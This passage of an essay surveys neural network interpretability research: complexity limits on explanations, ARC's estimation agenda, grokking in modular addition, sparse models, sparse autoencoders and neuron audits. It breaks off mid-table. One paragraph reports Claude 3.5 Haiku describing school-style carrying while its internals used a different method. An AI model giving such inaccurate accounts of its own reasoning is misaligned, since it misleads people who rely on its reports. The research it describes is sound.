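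We can try their questions on the first spam filter, which marks every message as spam unless it contains "meeting". Suppose it has rejected a message that contains only "free". The smallest change that would reverse the verdict is adding "meeting". The smallest set of facts that settles the verdict is the absence of "meeting". If we know only that a message contains "free", one of the two ways of filling in the rest makes it spam.

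With thousands of inputs, the difficulty depends on the kind of system. The decision diagrams in the table are flowcharts that check each input at most once on any path. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the verdict | fast | fast | NP-complete |
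| Whether given facts settle the verdict | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | fast | harder than NP-complete |
| Number of completions that give "yes" | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe the same of coNP-complete problems, which are NP-complete problems with the yes and no answers swapped, and of #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions. Multilayer networks are hard to analyse because their neurons can compute the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". A network can therefore encode a logical puzzle, and finding out whether any change to the inputs would reverse its output then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

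These results fit the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler systems, but they do not give a single ranking, because decision diagrams are better than perceptrons on one question and worse on another. Readable rules can also be hard to explain, since finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-complete even for a flowchart. MYCIN avoided this problem by printing the rules it had used, without checking whether fewer facts would have led to the same conclusion. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and an answer that a computer can find quickly may still not help a person understand the system.

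Finding a network's circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out its steps, is similarly difficult. Even 100 neurons have about 10^30 possible subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are infeasible in general for multilayer networks, including some that require only an approximate answer.

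The qualification "in general" matters because the theorems rule out a tool that quickly finds the best explanation for every possible network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle. Engineers regularly solve NP-complete problems with very large numbers of variables when they check chip designs, because real designs have structure that a solver can use. Trained networks may have helpful structure too. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they don't limit what researchers can learn about one particular network. But they don't show that real networks are easy to explain, and researchers have struggled to analyse even some tiny trained networks.

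### Estimating behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, no longer requires that a person be able to understand the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) from ARC propose writing explanations in a formal language. An explanation might be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would use it to estimate how the network behaves, and ARC would judge the explanation by how accurate the estimates are.

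The baseline is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is very poor at detecting rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a disaster is then 10^−18, so finding one would take about 10^18 random inputs on average. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately from about a million inputs and multiply the results.

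Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single run. ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a suitable program estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time. A practical version adds that another program can build the explanation alongside training, with a similar amount of computation. Since an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the program to do well on average over many random questions about the network.

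Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs. A rough calculation suggests that it outputs "yes" half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference is too big to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it, and an explanation can identify the cause. For example, the explanation might show that only ten of the inputs affect the output. A program can then check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer.

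The estimates also have to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not managed to define. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the idea as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The learning bound depends on that assumption. Under this rule, a program without information about a network's structure could not infer from seeing it output 1 on a hundred inputs that it usually outputs 1.

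ARC's best result so far concerns networks with random weights. A simple case is a single neuron that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero otherwise. If its inputs come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, whereas the average of 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole networks. Their program calculates the average output of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together, and sometimes relations among three or four. It uses the results for each layer to calculate the next, without running any inputs through the network.

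With 256 neurons in each layer and two hidden layers (those between input and output), the program's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers it was between 10 and 100 times smaller, and with eight the most detailed version of the program did worse than sampling. The program was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. That many random runs would almost always have produced no such event.

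But random networks have not learned anything. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights. By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, but only when training changes just the second layer. It has since started a public contest to improve its methods, again for random networks.

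David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the approach will extend to real models. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he observes that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so nothing inside the network can explain why those words belong together. Some such facts therefore have to be left unexplained. But an explanation that also takes "the model behaves well when asked to" as given is useless for safety, and Matolcsi knew of no good way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

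A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent falls when it loses its queen. It would accept brute facts only about the data, and would prefer simple ones. Nobody has yet explained a fully trained network in this way. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

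## Small networks whose learned methods were worked out

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's method from its parameters and internal activity. They have come closest to full success on small networks with simple tasks, where they know every right answer and can often run the network on every possible input.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a small transformer, the design behind most large language models. It had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons.

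The network received each number from 0 to 112 as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation "grokking".

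Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that activity inside such networks rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Neel Nanda then worked out from the weights that the network used these waves to represent each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and added the angles.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The number 5 becomes five sevenths of a full turn and 4 becomes four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends in the same place as two sevenths, the angle for 2. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

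cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4 these give −0.223 and 0.975, the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The network then scores every candidate answer c by how well its angle matches the total, and it does this on several circles at once. On circle k, each number sits at k times its usual angle, so the numbers come in a different order. With three circles, the score is

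score(c) = cos(2π(9 − c)/7) + cos(4π(9 − c)/7) + cos(6π(9 − c)/7)

| Candidate answer | Circle 1 | Circle 2 | Circle 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

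All three waves peak together only at the right answer. One circle would be enough in principle, but modulo 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, while the right one would score 1. The trained network mainly used five of the 56 possible circles (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nobody had programmed the network to do this. Its training data paired symbols with other symbols, and its objective rewarded only the right answer. Breaking a pattern into waves is a standard mathematical technique about two centuries old, and its familiarity probably helped the researchers.

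### How the team tested the explanation

Waves inside a network could be a side effect of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to see whether it behaved as they predicted. They found 433 neurons whose activity closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency, and replaced each neuron's output with the value given by its formula. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

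They also removed waves from the final scores. Removing any of the five main frequencies made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The five frequencies were therefore both necessary and sufficient for the network to do well. When the team blocked the channels that carried those frequencies from the neurons to the scores, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

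The team explained grokking by applying the same tests to copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed the wave method, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The cause was weight decay, a part of the training procedure that continually shrinks all the weights and so favours methods that work with smaller ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been hampering the general method.

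After 9,000 passes, the network had already learned most of the method, but someone looking only at its test scores would have concluded that it had learned nothing general. The team still could not have predicted when the scores would jump, and its measurements relied on already knowing which frequencies the finished network would use.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network given the numbers as pictures also generalised late and used waves and trigonometric identities. Researchers have found wave-like representations of numbers in language models too.

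### Clock and pizza

A network can also get every answer right by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that a network with ordinary attention used the method described above, which they called the clock. When they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight, the network used another method, which they called the pizza.

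The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but instead of adding the two points' angles, it averages the points, which gives the point halfway between them. Pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on the same line through the centre. For example, 5 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2 modulo 7, and the halfway points of these pairs lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the point is on, as if finding a slice of pizza.

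This fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their halfway point at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for the scores on one circle show the difference between the methods:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of answers right with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three.

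Both complete networks had perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by their scores rather than their answers. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. When the researchers varied how much of the ordinary attention they left in place, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

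Many networks appeared to use neither method. By a fairly strict definition, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the figure was 6 to 12 per cent. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for future study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different methods. They downloaded the two networks Zhong's team had published and studied all the neurons of a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc that the pizza method predicts. The same was true across hundreds of newly trained networks, and the two designs gave nearly identical results. In their view, a true clock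 is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the published pizza network, one group of neurons favours roughly every fourth answer. Other groups favour answers at different spacings, and all the groups together single out one answer.

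The two sides may both have measured correctly, since Zhong's team relied mainly on how the networks' scores behaved and their critics on the shapes formed by neurons in the middle of the networks. Both accept that the networks place numbers on circles and use a few frequencies. They still disagree about how the networks combine the two numbers, even though this is probably the most closely studied learned method. Their disagreement also puts in doubt part of Nanda's account of the individual neurons.

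### Comparing methods without stating them

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that compares two networks without a description of what either one does. They first alter parts of each network that do not affect the task, to produce variants that should still use the original method. If the two networks share a method, a network's internal activity should be no more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's. The score is near 1 when these two similarities can't be told apart and near 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

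Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks whose methods they already knew. They wrote six by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first and two counted duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each network and compared them. Variants of the same network scored high. Networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks.

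The middle figure suggests that methods can be the same to different degrees, which would make the argument about clocks and pizzas less puzzling. The test could also save work by letting researchers apply what they learn from a small network to a bigger one that matches it. But they would still have to work out one network's method, and the test depends on correctly identifying which parts of each network don't matter. Sun and Toneva also cite evidence that one circuit can fit several high-level descriptions and that several circuits can fit the same description, so an explanation can pass many tests even when others would pass them too.

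### A network that learned a textbook algorithm

Computer scientists have long known a good way to find the shortest distance from one place on a map to every other, called the Bellman-Ford algorithm. It starts with an estimate of 0 for the starting point and a very large number for everywhere else. At each step, it updates the estimate for every place by adding each neighbour's estimate to the length of the road from that neighbour and keeping the smallest result. Suppose the starting point is A, and the road from A to B is 5 km long, the road from A to C is 2 km, and the road from C to B is 1 km. B's estimate is 5 after one step and 3 after two.

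In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, to calculate distances over two such steps. The training maps had at most six places, and the test maps had up to 200. The researchers then searched automatically for the connections that mattered and found that ten of the 18,240 formed a circuit that carried out Bellman-Ford. On its own, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error was about 21,871.

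The result was less surprising than Nanda's. The network's designers had built in the step of taking the smallest value, and other researchers had already proved that a network like this, trained in a suitable way, must learn Bellman-Ford. Those researchers had also predicted the ten parameters. So this case mainly shows that the search can find a circuit when people know what it should look like.

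The team learned more from a related network, which they trained to give distances and also to say which places someone could reach from the start. The usual method for the second task, breadth-first search, marks the start, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and ignores the lengths of the roads. The network got every reachability question in the test right, but it was not using this method. It took the distance it had already calculated and applied a formula:

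reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance

Unreachable places keep their very large starting estimate, so they get a strongly negative score. This scoring is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answers in the available data but not in general. If a score below zero means unreachable, the network will call a place unreachable whenever the network's internal distance for it is above about 9, even if a road leads there. The test set included hundreds of maps much larger than those in training, but none revealed the problem, which He and colleagues found by reading the weights.

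The same search was less useful for explaining a network trained for seven tasks at once. It found circuits that accounted for much of the network's behaviour, and showed that related tasks shared connections. But these circuits had hundreds of connections or more, and He and colleagues did not translate them into step-by-step methods, which is harder than finding the circuits.

### Networks built to be easier to read

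Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons or use one neuron for several concepts.

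The team set 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the activity of every other part of the network fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

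A more complicated circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra text lowers the average. When they tested the complete model on long lists, it did give one bracket where two were needed. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too.

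The explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data the researchers already had. It also showed the team when not to trust the model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but far fewer in an ordinary model. Sparse models are therefore a partial exception to the rule that one weight deep inside a network means very little by itself.

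Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Interpreting each of three circuits that looked simple took a researcher about a day, and parts of the more complicated circuits still had several uses. The researchers also trained a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call this result preliminary.

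In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's weights so that it carries out a written algorithm for recognising textures in images, then train it on real data while limiting how far the weights can move. They write that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. The approach avoids having to discover the network's method after training, but it requires a reasonably good algorithm to start from.

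### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released a collection of small networks that are much harder to explain than their size suggests. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

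| Parameters | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | 100% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | partial |

ARC knows quite a lot about the 432-parameter network. Some of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one recent number is left out. This gave the researchers an idea for building a better network by hand. ARC does not call this understanding, though many people would, because its standard is stricter.

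Hilton applies ARC's idea of judging an explanation by the estimates it supports, here estimates of a network's accuracy. The practical test is again whether the estimate is as good as one made by sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC would consider passing even this test for the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

A harder test, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. Correctly guessing a coin toss counts as one bit of surprise. For someone who expected the modular addition network to guess at random, seeing it get all 12,769 pairs right would count as about 87,000 bits. A good explanation removes most of this surprise by showing why the answers had to be right, but adds some whenever it depends on a weight happening to have a suitable value. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than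 the amount of selection, also in bits, that training needed to find the network. For the smallest network in the table, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC thought plausibly met the standard.

This rules out explanations that only check every case. Such a check can prove that a network is accurate, but it leaves each success as a separate coincidence. Nanda's tests would not be enough for ARC either. His team's formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and they confirmed it by running the altered network, but they did not deduce from the weights that the other 5 per cent would never produce a wrong answer.

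ARC's standard seems too strict as a definition of knowing how something works. Gao and colleagues understood the bracket counter well enough to predict its failures, though they had no estimate of its overall accuracy. The strictness makes more sense given ARC's aim of ruling out rare disasters. An explanation that covers nearly all of a network's behaviour may leave out the part that produces a disaster. The shortcut in the reachability network shows that a large test set may also miss that part.

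In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from August, Hilton (2026) still called it surprisingly difficult to reach the practical target of matching the accuracy of sampling on these networks.

### What small networks can show about large ones

The modular addition network shows that training can produce a definite method that nobody wrote, and that people can later describe most of it. It is harder to say how often this happens, because researchers usually publish the cases they manage to explain, and they choose tasks whose mathematics they know. A rough count comes from MIPS, an automatic tool that turns small trained networks into readable code. Its makers tried it on a fixed set of 62 tasks, and it succeeded on 32, according to the research institute IAIFI.

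Hilton argues that people who want to understand models with billions of parameters should first be able to understand one with a few hundred. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a full explanation of one would have to cover how it does them. This seems right for full understanding, but someone might explain one important behaviour of a large model without explaining the rest, as Gao and colleagues did on a smaller scale. Size may not be the main obstacle. When Gao and colleagues made their sparse models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and easier to interpret.

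A more serious limitation is that these tasks have short solutions. Modular addition takes a few lines of trigonometry, and Bellman-Ford takes one formula. If recognising a cat or writing a good paragraph depends on an enormous number of details, as Lillicrap and Kording suggested, there may be no comparably short method for researchers to find. Gao and colleagues accept that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and researchers cannot determine whether they do from experiments on modular addition.

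## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers have to look inside capable language models to find out whether they work in ways that people can describe. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a set of neurons takes the updated list as input and adds to it. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation, a measure of how strongly it responds to the token, and adds the result. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1.6 million of these neurons.

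To work out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the model on a large amount of text, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for something they have in common. They can also switch the neuron off or force it on, and see how the output changes.

### Superposition

For many neurons, the passages seemed to have nothing in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

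The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with an overlapping combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one possible reason for the polysemanticity people observe.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. Two numbers define a point on a flat surface, which has room for only two directions at right angles. When each feature was usually absent, the network still stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

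The network reads a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, although the last four should be 0. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero removes the false readings.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
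|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. If features rarely occur together, such errors are rare, and storing five features imperfectly is better than storing two perfectly. With thousands of numbers instead of two, enormously many arrows can be nearly perpendicular to each other.

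If large models do the same, a single neuron takes part in many concepts, and studying neurons one by one will reveal little. Researchers therefore looked for a way to recover the arrows.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. If x is the model's activity on one token, the autoencoder calculates

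f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity so that most features stay at zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so people or other language models have to label them afterwards.

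In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's output and was not merely correlated with the topic.

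However, the features left out a lot. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing a model's activity at one layer with the best autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers reported this damage as a change in loss, which made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computation.

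Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with him, described sparse autoencoders as the field's biggest bet and said they had fallen short of early expectations. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure whether its work helped.

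### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Anthropic then tried to trace how features produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map the steps from one particular prompt to the next word.

To make a graph, the researchers first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. It learns to predict what a model's neurons will add to the list of numbers, using a few features at a time, and it then stands in for the neurons. For the chosen prompt, the researchers hold the attention fixed at the values it took in the real model. They also add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output matches exactly. With these held fixed, the input to any feature is a simple sum:

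input to a feature = sum of (activation of an earlier feature × strength of the connection) + corrections + a constant

Each product becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers remove weak arrows, group similar features, and test the result by suppressing features in the real model.

Researchers gave Haiku the sum 36 + 59. They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what it responded to. A feature that responds to a particular total shows up as a diagonal line, and one that responds to a pair of last digits shows up as a grid of dots ten apart.

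The graph had two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92. On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activated a feature for that pair, which led to a feature for totals ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone. If the rough path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. This method never carries a one from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already allows for it. The estimate must be fairly good, though. If the range were 83 to 92, the method would give 85.

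When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The human text it was trained on contains many descriptions of this method, which schools teach, but nothing in that training requires the model to do sums the way it describes them.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. Anyone who assumed that the model adds the way schools teach would have had no reason to look there.

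In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reported that three other models arrange numbers on circles and add them by something like the clock method from modular addition. This differs from the previous account, but the two may be compatible, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit and one that repeats every hundred gives a rough idea of size.

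Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said understanding even a short prompt took a few hours of work. The published examples come from the successful cases. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they do not explain why it attended to one word rather than another. Still, the researchers found a method that was missing from Haiku's own explanation and that its makers had not designed.

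### The return to neurons

Because autoencoders and transcoders always miss something, some researchers reconsidered neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation about as sparsely using its neurons as using autoencoder features. A circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control how the model made verbs agree with their subjects.

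In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped to discover polysemantic neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the original evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

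Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He applied later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition were the cause of uninterpretable neurons, those in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things.

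This is a good test for InceptionV1, but it doesn't show what happens in other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account than the directions along which the network's activity varies most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's design too.

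In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used weaker tools on an older model.

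The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began training as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and regards it as a single job with an offshoot. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two. Weak activations also make jobs harder to count, since a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and asks readers to treat the 90 per cent as a rough pointer. I would not be surprised if a stricter rater got a much lower number while agreeing with him about what each neuron responds to.

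### Testing the neurons

Goodfire followed the essay in November with more systematic measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. The experts chosen in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 most active and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

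Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies here. According to a scaling formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, raising a loss of 2.0 by 2.9 per cent is equivalent to cutting the training computation to about a third. They fitted the formula to older models, so this is only a rough guide.

Goodfire's AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron they studied does, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish random text from passages where the neuron fired with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active. Using a description, a model could also write text that made the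 neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This last result is impressive because a description that merely summarised the collected passages would be unlikely to achieve it.

The 95 per cent figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron does so. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

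inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity result holds at other sizes. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, which do not use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

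| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
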